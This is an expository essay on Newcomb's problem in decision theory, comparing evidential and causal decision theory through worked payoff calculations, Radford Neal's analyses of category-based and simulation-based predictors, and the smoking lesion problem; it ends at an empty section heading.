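# Decision-making when your choices are predicted from your dispositions

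## The basic problem of being predicted

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts, given what it believes and wants. In a standard problem, the agent does not know which state the world is in, so it considers how good each act would be in each possible state and picks the act that does best on balance. A special difficulty arises when the unknown state includes someone else's prediction of the agent's choice. The predictor has studied the agent, predicted what it will do, and acted on that prediction before the agent chooses.

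Most discussion of this difficulty uses one example, Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. In Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who tests a theory of human psychology by measuring the state of people's brains and then predicting what they will do. In this version, the prediction is based on facts about the agent and doesn't require seeing into the future.

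### From the examination to the choice

The statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes the problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A participant enters an examination room, where the predictor may study them by any means that does not alter how they think. The predictor may also know something of their history. It then forecasts whether the participant will take one box or two. It puts $1,000 in a transparent box whatever the forecast. It puts $1 million in an opaque box if it expects the participant to take that box alone, and otherwise leaves it empty. After that, nobody can change the contents.

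The participant goes to a deliberation room only at this point, with plenty of time and pencil and paper. They know the rules and the predictor's accuracy, but not the forecast. They then take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keep whatever money is inside.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
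| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To exclude side issues, Neal also assumes that participants care only about the money, value each extra dollar equally, and have no reputation to protect for a later round.

Four things in this story are easy to confuse. The *disposition* is whatever lasting feature of the participant makes one choice more likely than the other, such as a character trait, a habit of reasoning or a brain state. The predictor looks for signs of it in the examination room. The *forecast* is the predictor's conclusion, which determines what goes into the opaque box. The *deliberation* is the thinking the participant does afterwards, and the *act* is taking one box or two. The predictor fills the boxes without having observed the deliberation or the act, so it can be right about them only because they tend to follow from the disposition.

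Neal holds that a disposition is not yet a decision. Participants may have thought about the problem before they arrived, but they are still free to think again and reach a different conclusion. "Free" here has its ordinary sense, which doesn't require that their choice have no causes. Some philosophers disagree. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn thinks the decision exists before the forecast, even if the participant has never considered the question, because later thought only reveals a latent view. If Spohn is right, the examination detects the decision itself, and deliberation is a slow way of finding out what it was. Neal objects that people do reconsider and change their minds. This seems right as a description of deliberation, but it doesn't settle how often a good predictor would foresee the change.

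The timing of the forecast also matters. Several readers of *Scientific American* wrote that their choice would depend on whether the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to consider the problem. If it did, they would do their best to resolve on one box so that the predictor would detect that resolve, and some hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit, but part of their plan is sound. Thinking can influence the forecast only if it comes before the forecast, which is why Neal insists that the participant have plenty of time once the boxes are full.

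### Two rankings of the acts

The two main theories of rational choice rank the acts differently. Both theories start from *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that it forecast correctly given that the participant takes one box. Neal assumes that this probability is the same given that the participant takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by the outcome to be expected given that the agent performs it. If S ranges over the possible states, here the two forecasts, the value of an act A is

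```
V(A) = sum over S of  P(S given A) × value(S and A)
```

where P(S given A) is the agent's credence in S on the supposition that it does A. With R = 0.9 the sums come out as follows.

```
V(one box)   = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0      = $900,000
V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000  = $101,000
```

So EDT favours one box, by $799,000. To find where it stops doing so, leave R as a variable. One-boxing has the higher value when

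```
R × 1,000,000  >  (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000
```

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. Adding 1,000,000R to both sides gives 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, and therefore R > 0.5005.

| Accuracy R | EDT value of one box | EDT value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
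| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends taking only the opaque box even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip, because the prize in that box is a thousand times the sure one. If it were only ten times as large, the predictor's accuracy would have to exceed 0.55. Nozick thought in 1969 that the problem needed a nearly infallible predictor, and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts that people would all choose that way, but in any case near-certainty has no special role in the EDT calculation. In his review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a version in which an evil genius scanned someone's brain several years ago and is right only 60 per cent of the time, and the theories still conflict.

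Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they can be expected to cause. When the states S are beyond the agent's influence, as the forecast is, the formula becomes

```
U(A) = sum over S of  P(S) × value(S and A)
```

The only change is that P(S) replaces P(S given A), so the agent uses the same present credence about the forecast for both acts. We write p for the agent's credence that the opaque box holds the million.

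```
U(one box)   = p × $1,000,000
U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
             = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000
```

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The payoff table shows this without probabilities, since the lower entry in each column is $1,000 higher than the upper one. An act that does better than another in every state *dominates* it. R does not appear in the CDT formula. The predictor's accuracy may affect how confident the agent is that the million is there, but p contributes equally to both acts and cancels out when the agent compares them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a one-boxer facing a perfect predictor would still have done better by taking both boxes, so it is an oversimplification to hold, as some philosophers do, that one-boxing becomes plainly rational once the predictor is certain to be right.

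Philosophers developed the causal formula between 1972 and 1981. In a letter of May 1972, Robert Stalnaker (1980, *Letter to David Lewis*) proposed that agents weigh outcomes by the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would happen". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished the resulting theory from evidential decision theory. David Lewis's 1981 version uses "dependency hypotheses", which are complete accounts of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. The agent works out how good an act would be under each hypothesis, then averages the results, weighted by its credence in each hypothesis. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that, given some technical assumptions, Lewis's formula and the earlier one agree wherever it is settled what outcome each act would have.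 In Newcomb's problem, both reduce to the simple formula above because the forecast would have been the same whichever act the agent performed.

### Whether dominance applies

Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who argues that he should not study because studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning therefore needs a restriction, and one-boxers can ask whether a proper restriction would exclude its use in Newcomb's problem.

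One-boxers can support their case by drawing the table differently. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set the usual table beside one whose columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". In the second table, one-boxing pays $1 million if the predictor is correct and nothing if it is mistaken, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is correct and $1,001,000 if it is mistaken, so neither act dominates. The predictor is correct with probability R whichever act the agent chooses, so the table looks like a proper basis for an expected-value calculation.

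Nozick considered using dominance only when the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one performs, which would settle the matter in the one-boxers' favour. He rejected this rule because of cases in which an act is a sign of some inherited condition but does not contribute to it, and concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state. Redrawing the table therefore cannot resolve the dispute, since the choice between the tables already depends on whether a probabilistic link without influence should matter. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out that it did. Their caution seems sensible for a real and poorly understood predictor, but the standard problem stipulates that the contents were settled beforehand.

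### What it means for an act to be evidence

Stalnaker's letter defines the link that EDT counts and CDT ignores. An act A is *evidentially relevant* to a state S when the credence P(S given A) differs from P(S), so learning that one had done A would change one's confidence in S. A can be evidentially relevant to S without having any effect on it.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and faces a predictor with R = 0.9. Its credence that the million is in the opaque box is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Learning that it will take one box would raise this credence to 0.9, and learning that it will take both would lower it to 0.1, so the act is strong evidence about the forecast. EDT uses 0.9 to evaluate taking one box and 0.1 to evaluate taking both. CDT uses 0.5 for both acts, which gives an expected payoff of $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two.

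Two-boxers accept that taking both boxes is evidence that the million is missing. Stalnaker says that after taking both, it is rational to bet that one has missed the million. But he sees no reason to wish one had chosen otherwise, since a different act would have changed the betting odds and not the facts. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of the 1981 paper, calls the evidential policy "managing the news". Nozick made a similar point in reply to correspondents who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. He said that someone who follows the dominance argument expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. One-boxers find that hard to accept, and point out that people who take one box end up richer.

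### The questions that follow

These calculations all use the predictor's accuracy across people in general as one participant's credence that a particular forecast is correct. This needs justification, because a participant might suspect that they belong to a minority whom the predictor predicts badly. That is easier to believe when it errs one time in ten than when it errs one time in ten thousand. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the participant knows, including how their deliberation is going, should change how accurate they expect the predictor to be, given either act.

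Schmidtz and Wright, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, note that "90 per cent accurate" is ambiguous. Suppose nine people in ten take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two boxes every time. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but every one-boxer gets nothing, so even EDT would favour taking both. An agent needs to know how the predictor makes its forecasts before it can tell what its own choice indicates about the prediction.

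Another doubt is that acting might give the agent no new evidence about the prediction if it could first learn the facts that the predictor relied on. José Luis Bermúdez, in an essay that Gallow reviews, argues that realistic agents are in this position. For them P(S given A) would equal P(S), and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Whether he is right depends on whether people can learn everything the predictor used by introspection.

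The agent's credence that the million is there also depends on what it expects itself to do. The credence of 0.5 in the example above came from an even split between the two acts. An agent 90 per cent sure that it would take both boxes would put the chance of the million at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. This shift doesn't affect the causal argument in Newcomb's problem, because p cancels. In related problems where no act dominates, however, the agent's forecast of its own choice can change which act looks best while it is still deciding. Some philosophers doubt that an agent can have such credences about a choice it is still making.

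Philosophers also have not settled whether to judge the rationality of the act, the disposition behind it, or the whole decision procedure. Someone who knew about the examination in advance would do well to become a committed one-boxer, since the predictor responds to the disposition and a million dollars depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causal theorists can accept this by holding that it is rational to cultivate the disposition to take one box, although actually taking one box is still irrational. One can instead assess the decision procedure as a whole, because both the predictor's forecast and the participant's act reflect it. These judgements differ because the predictor examined the participant before the choice.

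## How a forecast is made and whether it applies to you

A participant can use the predictor's general accuracy, R, as her own credence that a forecast is correct only in some cases, depending on how the predictor makes its forecasts and how much she knows about the method.

Under Neal's condition, nothing she knows may change that credence, given either act. If B stands for everything she knows that might bear on the forecast, then

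```
P(forecast correct given one box and B)    = R
P(forecast correct given both boxes and B) = R
```

B includes the rules of the problem, the value of R, and private facts, such as whether she hated her decision theory course, has a headache, or leaned towards one box a minute ago. These facts can change how likely she thinks she is to take both boxes. But once we suppose a particular act, they must not change how likely she thinks the forecast is to match it. This condition can fail even when the predictor is right about the same proportion of one-boxers and two-boxers, for example when it forecasts from categories.

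### Forecasts from categories

A predictor can forecast your choice with existing technology by sorting people into categories and using data on how people in your category have chosen. Neal illustrates this with four yes-or-no attributes, which give sixteen categories: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. An attribute can help even if it has no influence on the choice. Height, for example, might be informative only because it is correlated with sex.

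In a simple case adapted from one of Neal's, half of 1,000 participants come from group A, in which 80 per cent take one box, and half come from group B, in which 20 per cent do. The predictor forecasts that each participant will make the majority choice of their group.

| | Forecast for everyone in the group | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (500 people) | One box | 400 | 100 |
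| Group B (500 people) | Both boxes | 100 | 400 |

The predictor is right about 400 of the 500 one-boxers and 400 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.8 for both.

Suppose a participant doesn't know her group. Her choice is then evidence about her group, which determined the forecast. If she takes one box, her credence that she belongs to group A should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because four in five one-boxers belong to that group. Her credence that the opaque box holds the million should also rise to 0.8. If she takes both boxes, both credences should fall to 0.2. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000.

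Now suppose that she knows she is in group A, what the rates are, and how the predictor uses them. Before deciding, she can deduce that the million is in the box. If she takes both boxes, she will be one of the people the predictor gets wrong. Her credence that the forecast is correct is 1 given one box and 0 given both, so Neal's requirement is not met. EDT now values one box at $1,000,000 and both at $1,001,000. For a similarly informed member of group B, the values are $0 and $1,000. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in either group, as CDT does, although the predictor is still right 80 per cent of the time.

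Most people would know something in between. Someone might know her category but have little idea how its members choose, so her own act is a small sample of what people like her do. Neal works through this case with R = 0.7, two categories, and a participant who starts with no opinion about the rates. If the categories are equally large, her credence that the forecast is correct is exactly 0.7, whichever category she is in and whichever act she chooses. If one category contains 80 per cent of the population, her credence is about 0.72 if she belongs to it and 0.63 if she doesn't. The figures differ because the overall record mostly reflects the larger category.

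Participants with opinions about the rates can depart much further from R. In one of Neal's cases, a member of the smaller category should be 77 per cent confident in the forecast if she takes one box, but only 29 per cent confident if she takes both. The theories still conflict in her case. Her credence in the million is 0.769 given one box and 0.713 given both, so EDT values the acts at $769,000 and $714,000 and favours one box. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given one box than given both. Neal's condition justifies putting R into the usual formula, but EDT and CDT can still disagree when it fails. Their disagreement disappears only when the participant knows so much that her act gives her almost no further evidence about the million.

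### The philosophy student

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) sets the problem in a game show. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single working parent, reasons that most people who take one box win the million, so she takes only the opaque box and wins. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates have just scoffed at that choice. She mentions that Cassandra asked her only about being a philosophy student. She then takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000, saying that she would have got nothing if she had taken only the opaque box.

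Neal points out that the student is right to take both boxes, although the three philosophers favour one-boxing and their story suggests that her cleverness hurt her. She knows the one fact that Cassandra used, and her classmates' reaction has shown her how philosophy students choose. Like the informed member of group B, she can therefore deduce that the box is empty. Taking only that box would have earned her nothing, and taking both was also the right choice under EDT.

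Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just begun philosophy after a career in military intelligence, and that her classmates keep quiet. She may then not know what philosophy students usually do, and could treat her own choice as a sign of it. But her unusual career creates a new problem, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers. The student's choice is informative in the usual way only if she doesn't know what philosophy students do and also regards herself as a typical one.

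The flaw in the vignette doesn't refute the paper's main argument, which requires only a predictor whose success is no accident. Viger and colleagues argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time, so the interview and the choice belong to one process. They compare this to a golf swing, where the follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, yet a golfer who plans to leave it out will hit the ball badly. The comparison is less persuasive when applied to someone who first considers the problem after the boxes are full. The golfer's plan to stop short affects her swing before contact, but this participant had no plan for the predictor to detect, only whatever disposition would later produce one.

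### Whether real people could face the problem

Several philosophers have doubted that Newcomb's problem can arise. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything people naturally take the problem to specify. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls even a version with a 90 per cent accurate predictor science fiction that no real person will ever face. Bermúdez examined supposed real-life examples and concluded that none was a genuine Newcomb problem. He challenged others to describe a case fully and explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the conditional credences that the problem requires.

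Neal's answer is category prediction. His predictor first has to find out how people in each category actually choose. Asking them about a hypothetical case would be unreliable, so it uses faked evidence to convince a sample of them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of some stated accuracy, and records their choices. If those choices would not support forecasts of that accuracy, it states a lower figure to a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the stated figure. Later participants can then have a true belief about its accuracy, based on genuine results.

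The predictor must make a further adjustment to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose 80 per cent of people are in a category where 5 per cent take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55 per cent do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. It can bring both figures to 77 per cent by forecasting one box for about 14 per cent of the larger category, chosen at random.

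Neal's case for the credences relies on participants not knowing how the predictor classifies them. People know their age and birthplace, but few know their brain volume or which gene variants they carry, and the predictor can keep its categories secret. He accepts that private knowledge is a greater threat, because every participant knows a great deal about herself that the predictor doesn't. For example, a participant who thinks of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes might doubt that the predictor foresaw it.

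He tests this by adding private categories, such as whether the participant has developed a headache while deliberating. With R at 0.7, private categories of equal size make no difference to her credence in the forecast. It falls to 0.56 if she has a private trait that only 20 per cent of people share, and rises to 0.73 if she is among the other 80 per cent. Even 0.56 is well above the 0.5005 at which EDT begins to favour one box. These calculations assume that the participant starts with similar expectations about every category, but people often have definite views about how others like them behave.

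Neal acknowledges that whether anyone could arrange a valid case is an empirical question, and he shows only that such a case is easy to imagine without anything fantastic. That seems a fair answer to Bermúdez, provided that the participant really cannot find out what the predictor used. It only partly answers Mackie, who had a highly accurate predictor in mind, because Neal himself thinks that category prediction could not predict human beings with near-perfect accuracy.

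Others think even the description of the problem is faulty. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb’s Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects to the usual picture in which an earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the decision. He argues that the brain state that matters is the one that constitutes the decision, which does not yet exist when the predictor acts. If the predictor relies on an earlier state, the participant might still decide differently from what that state indicates, and he thinks a reliable predictor rules this out. This objection has some force against a predictor that never fails, but a predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time needs only an earlier feature that usually leads to the decision, and the exceptions are its mistakes. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb’s Hidden Regress*, go further and argue that the circumstances that supposedly define the problem generate a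 regress, so nobody can set it up properly.

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) argues that the problem doesn't specify which probabilities depend on which. It assigns the one-box and two-box arguments to two incompatible Bayes nets, which are diagrams of such dependencies. On this view, the paradox comes from an imprecise story rather than a conflict of principles. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford make a similar claim, and offer one reading in which the forecast and the choice are statistically independent. Neal replies that this reading removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. CDT doesn't need this reading, because two-boxers already accept that the choice is evidence about the forecast.

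A participant might also think that rational deliberation makes her an exception. Gallow describes Reuben Stern's suggestion that people are unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to them. A rational participant would then be among the few whom the predictor cannot predict, and EDT would advise her to take both boxes. Gallow accepts this result but denies that the dispute between the theories is about predictability, because CDT recommends both boxes whether or not the participant is predictable. Stern's suggestion is also hard to reconcile with ordinary experience, since we often predict what sensible people will do because they are sensible.

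There is a little direct evidence that forecasts can succeed. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded participants' mouse movements while they read an explanation of the task and made their decision. The researchers predicted 73 per cent of decisions from these movements before participants made them. They also found that response time, which they took as a sign of indecision, was related to how consistent a participant's movements were before and during the decision.

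If the forecasts were 73 per cent accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT would value taking one box at $730,000 and taking both at $271,000. But Tabatabaeian and colleagues published only a one-paragraph conference abstract, which doesn't give the sample size, the stakes or the accuracy for each choice. If 73 per cent of the participants made the same choice, always predicting that choice would have been just as accurate. The movements may also reflect thinking already under way, whereas in Newcomb's problem the forecast comes before the final deliberation. The study gives some reason to think that people reveal their leanings early, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a working Newcomb predictor.

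### Choosing when the forecast comes from a category

Knowing how the predictor works may also help settle what to do. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem*, argues that the usual arguments for taking one box and for taking two are incomplete until we consider how the predictor makes its forecast, and that considering this supports a form of CDT. Neal reaches a similar conclusion using a simpler problem with only one category.

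In this *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. Participants know that the proportion who take one box is either 80 per cent or 20 per cent, and they start with equal credence in each. The predictor knows which it is. It fills every opaque box if one-boxers are the majority and leaves every one empty otherwise. A participant who regards herself as typical should treat her own act as evidence about the majority. If she takes one box, her credence that 80 per cent do so becomes

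```
(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8
```

EDT therefore recommends one box, for the same reason as in the original problem. But everyone in her population has the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. This means the one-boxers cannot cite their wealth as proof that they chose well.

Neal hopes this will make the causal argument more intuitive, and it probably does for many readers, but it won't convince a committed evidentialist. Across many such populations, half of each kind, the average one-boxer would still receive $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000. One-boxers can therefore make their old argument again by comparing everyone at once, and we still have to decide which comparison matters.

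Neal uses a different argument for the step back to individual forecasts. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it has seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant doesn't know which of these it used or how they relate to her choice. Neal thinks that if she learned every connection, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this would be true whatever the connections were, he concludes that she should take both even without knowing them.

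Pollock makes the same inference in a story that Neal retells. A gene variant inclines people to one choice or the other, and the predictor uses it to make the forecast. A participant can pay $500 for a genetic test before choosing. Whichever variant she found, she would do best to take both boxes, so Pollock concludes that she should take both without buying the test. Ahmed rejects the inference. Her act is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so he treats the choices before and after it as different problems that may have different answers.

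Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it commits him to the view that a participant should sometimes refuse free information that bears directly on her decision. Suppose that a participant from group A or B can learn her group for free. If she takes one box without knowing her group, she expects $800,000. If she learns her group, she will take both boxes, and with even odds on the group she expects $501,000. Under EDT she should therefore refuse to learn it, provided that choosing to learn is not itself a sign of her group. Many people will find that hard to accept, though an evidentialist can answer that she expects to be much richer if she refuses.

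### Forecasts by simulation

Categories become less useful as the predictor demands more accuracy, because narrower categories contain fewer people to learn from. Someone's choice might also depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy like 99.99 per cent would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thinking in detail, along with the room around them. His conclusion rests on a judgement about how variable people's choices are. If nearly everyone had firm habits of choice, predictions from narrow categories might be more accurate than he expects.

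The predictor would scan the participant's brain and body in the examination room, simulate them faster than real time, and fill the boxes according to what the simulated participant did. Nobody can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy because nobody can duplicate an arbitrary quantum state without disturbing it. Nobody yet knows how sensitive human thought is to fine detail, so we can't say whether an imperfect copy would usually make the same choice. Neal suspects that for some people the copy would quite often decide differently.

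Simulation would be much easier if the participant were an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer. The predictor could copy its state exactly, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings, and forecast its choice perfectly. Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for such a participant is the same as for a human. The right choice may depend on whether two identical runs amount to two conscious beings or one.

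In 1979, Lewis discussed replicas as an ideal means of prediction and imagined putting a replica of himself in a replica of his predicament. According to Neal, Lewis and others overlooked a consequence that Scott Aaronson and Neal himself later discussed. If a simulation of the participant is detailed enough to be conscious, it has the same kind of experiences as the real participant, so someone deliberating about the boxes cannot tell whether she is the participant or the simulation.

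This changes the causal calculation. If she is the real participant, the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking one box instead of both costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, her act determines the forecast, and taking one box puts $1 million into the real participant's opaque box. Assume she wants the real participant to have as much money as possible in both cases, and let c be her credence that she is the copy.

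```
U(one box) − U(both boxes) = c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000
```

If there is one copy and one real participant, and she can't tell which she is, the probability c that she is the copy is 1/2. One-boxing is then ahead by $500,000 − $500, or $499,500. CDT recommends one box here because the copy's choice causes the money to be there. The two options break even when 1,001,000c = 1,000, so c is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

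| Credence of being the copy | CDT's advantage for one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% (exactly 1/1,001) | $0 |
| 1% | $9,010 |
| 50% | $499,500 |

The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this calculation. EDT also favours one box, by $999,000 × R, which is nearly twice CDT's figure when R is close to 1. EDT's figure is larger because it includes the evidence her act gives about what the other version of her does, while CDT's includes only the effects of her own act. Neal concludes that cases with near-perfect prediction cannot help us choose between the theories. If the appeal of one-boxing is greatest when the predictor almost never errs, a causal theorist can take one box in those cases and still take both when the forecast is based on a category the chooser belongs to.

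### Whether you might be the copy, and what it would want

The argument assumes that a simulation can be conscious. Neal adopts *functionalism*, the view that whether something is a mind depends on how its states work together and not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects this view may hold that the simulation has no experiences. She knows that she has experiences, so she can be certain that she is not the simulation. Neal thinks she should then treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes.

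Some doubt about functionalism isn't enough to make CDT recommend two-boxing again. Suppose she is only 1 per cent confident that the simulation is conscious, and thinks that if it is, she has a one-half chance of being it. Her credence that she is the copy is then 0.5 per cent, five times the break-even point, and CDT still favours one box by about $4,000. She would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that the copy has no experiences for CDT to favour two boxes. It is also odd to make the choice depend on whether the copy is conscious, because an unconscious simulation would go through the same steps and reach the same answer. FDT avoids this by considering the output of the shared procedure, whether or not the copy has experiences.

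The copy's desires matter just as much. The predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it has chosen, so it will never spend any money. If it cares only about what happens to itself, its choice won't affect anything it wants. In that case, the participant should decide as if she were real, and the theories conflict as before.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the copy not to care about the real participant, because their thoughts are nearly identical and the copy never becomes sure that it isn't the real one. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute. Someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future, and self-interest would have no purpose. This argument goes too far, because people usually care about their future selves as continuations of their present lives who will remember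 them, and the real participant will not remember being the copy. A selfish copy therefore seems possible, even if most people would not think that way.

The argument can survive a good deal of selfishness, however. Suppose that the copy values each dollar for the real participant at some fraction s of what the real participant would. With c at 1/2, CDT favours one box if

```
s × $1,000,000 > $1,000
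```

that is, if s is greater than 0.001. Caring a thousandth as much would be the break-even point.

The rules of Newcomb's problem raise a more awkward difficulty for prediction by simulation. Participants are supposed to be sure of the setup, including that the boxes are filled before they choose, but someone who may be a simulated copy cannot be sure of this. Neal accepts that a strict reader could exclude simulation for this reason, but he thinks a near-perfect version of the problem would then be impossible. His rules also exclude any concern for what other participants receive. The causal argument for taking one box depends on the copy caring what the real participant receives, so it fails under this rule if the two count as different people. If they count as the same person, that concern is ordinary self-interest and the argument holds.

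## When one disposition causes both the forecast and the choice

A participant who is sure she is not a simulated copy knows that her choice comes too late to affect the forecast, yet the two still tend to match. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a *common cause*, a factor that influences both. The forecast doesn't cause the choice, because the participant never learns what the forecast was. That leaves a common cause, and her disposition is the obvious candidate.

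*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012) sets out the diagrams that make such claims precise. Each point in a diagram stands for a variable, something that can turn out in more than one way. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In the diagram for Newcomb's problem, the disposition has arrows to the forecast and the choice, and each of those has an arrow to the payout. No arrow runs from the choice to the forecast.

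A diagram of this kind has consequences for probabilities. The usual assumption, called the *causal Markov condition*, is that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its effects can tell us more about it. The disposition therefore *screens off* the choice from the forecast:

```
P(forecast given disposition and choice) = P(forecast given disposition)
```

The earlier case, in which the predictor sorted participants into groups A and B, is an example. If we don't know a participant's group, her choice is evidence about the forecast. Once we know her group and how the predictor uses it, we learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice.

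### The smoking lesion

Philosophers often study this structure using a medical story without a predictor. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In the story, unlike in reality, smoking is harmless. Suppose that 20 per cent of people carry the lesion, and that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers smoke. Whether or not they smoke, 60 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of non-carriers get cancer. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows:

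| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (200) | 160 | 96 | 40 | 24 |
| Others (800) | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Everyone | 320 | 112 (35%) | 680 | 88 (12.9%) |

Smokers get cancer nearly three times as often as non-smokers because half of them carry the lesion, compared with about 6 per cent of non-smokers. But smoking does not change the cancer rate among carriers (60 per cent) or non-carriers (10 per cent).

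Now suppose that a government makes all 1,000 people smoke. Forcing them to smoke doesn't change anyone's genes, so there are still 200 carriers, of whom 120 get cancer, and 800 others, of whom 80 do. The cancer rate is 20 per cent, the same as it would be if the government made everyone abstain.

When we *condition* on smoking, we ask how common cancer is among people who in fact smoke, whereas when we *intervene* on smoking, we ask how common it would be if something from outside determined whether people smoked. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory, writes the intervention as "do".

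```
P(cancer given smoking)     = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35
P(cancer given do(smoking)) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20
```

Both lines use the same cancer rates for carriers and non-carriers. They differ only in the share of carriers, which is 50 per cent among actual smokers and 20 per cent in the whole population. On the diagram, intervening means erasing every arrow that points to smoking and keeping the others. Randomised trials rely on the same idea. A researcher who assigns people to a treatment at random breaks any link between the treatment and the habits or genes that would otherwise have led people to choose it.

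EDT conditions on the act and CDT intervenes on it. Suppose someone values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and knows nothing about herself beyond the population's statistics. EDT gives smoking a value of −2.5 and abstaining about −1.3, so it recommends abstaining. CDT gives −1 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so it recommends smoking. If smoking did raise everyone's risk by 5 percentage points, CDT would count only those 5 points against it, while EDT would count the whole gap between smokers and non-smokers, which would then be about 27 points.

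Few philosophers would advise her to abstain when smoking is harmless. Defenders of EDT can answer that her craving would already be evidence about the lesion, so smoking would give her no further evidence that she has it (the *tickle defence*). A two-boxer will instead argue that the lesion corresponds to the disposition and cancer to the forecast, so someone who would smoke should also take both boxes.

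The same statistical pattern holds in the example with groups A and B, where the opaque box is full for 80 per cent of those who take it alone and for 20 per cent of those who take both. If the organisers made everyone take one box, or made everyone take both, after the predictor had filled them, half the opaque boxes would be full in either case. The average payout would be $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. A one-boxer who would smoke in the lesion problem therefore has to identify some difference between the cases.

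### Whether the decision causes the forecast

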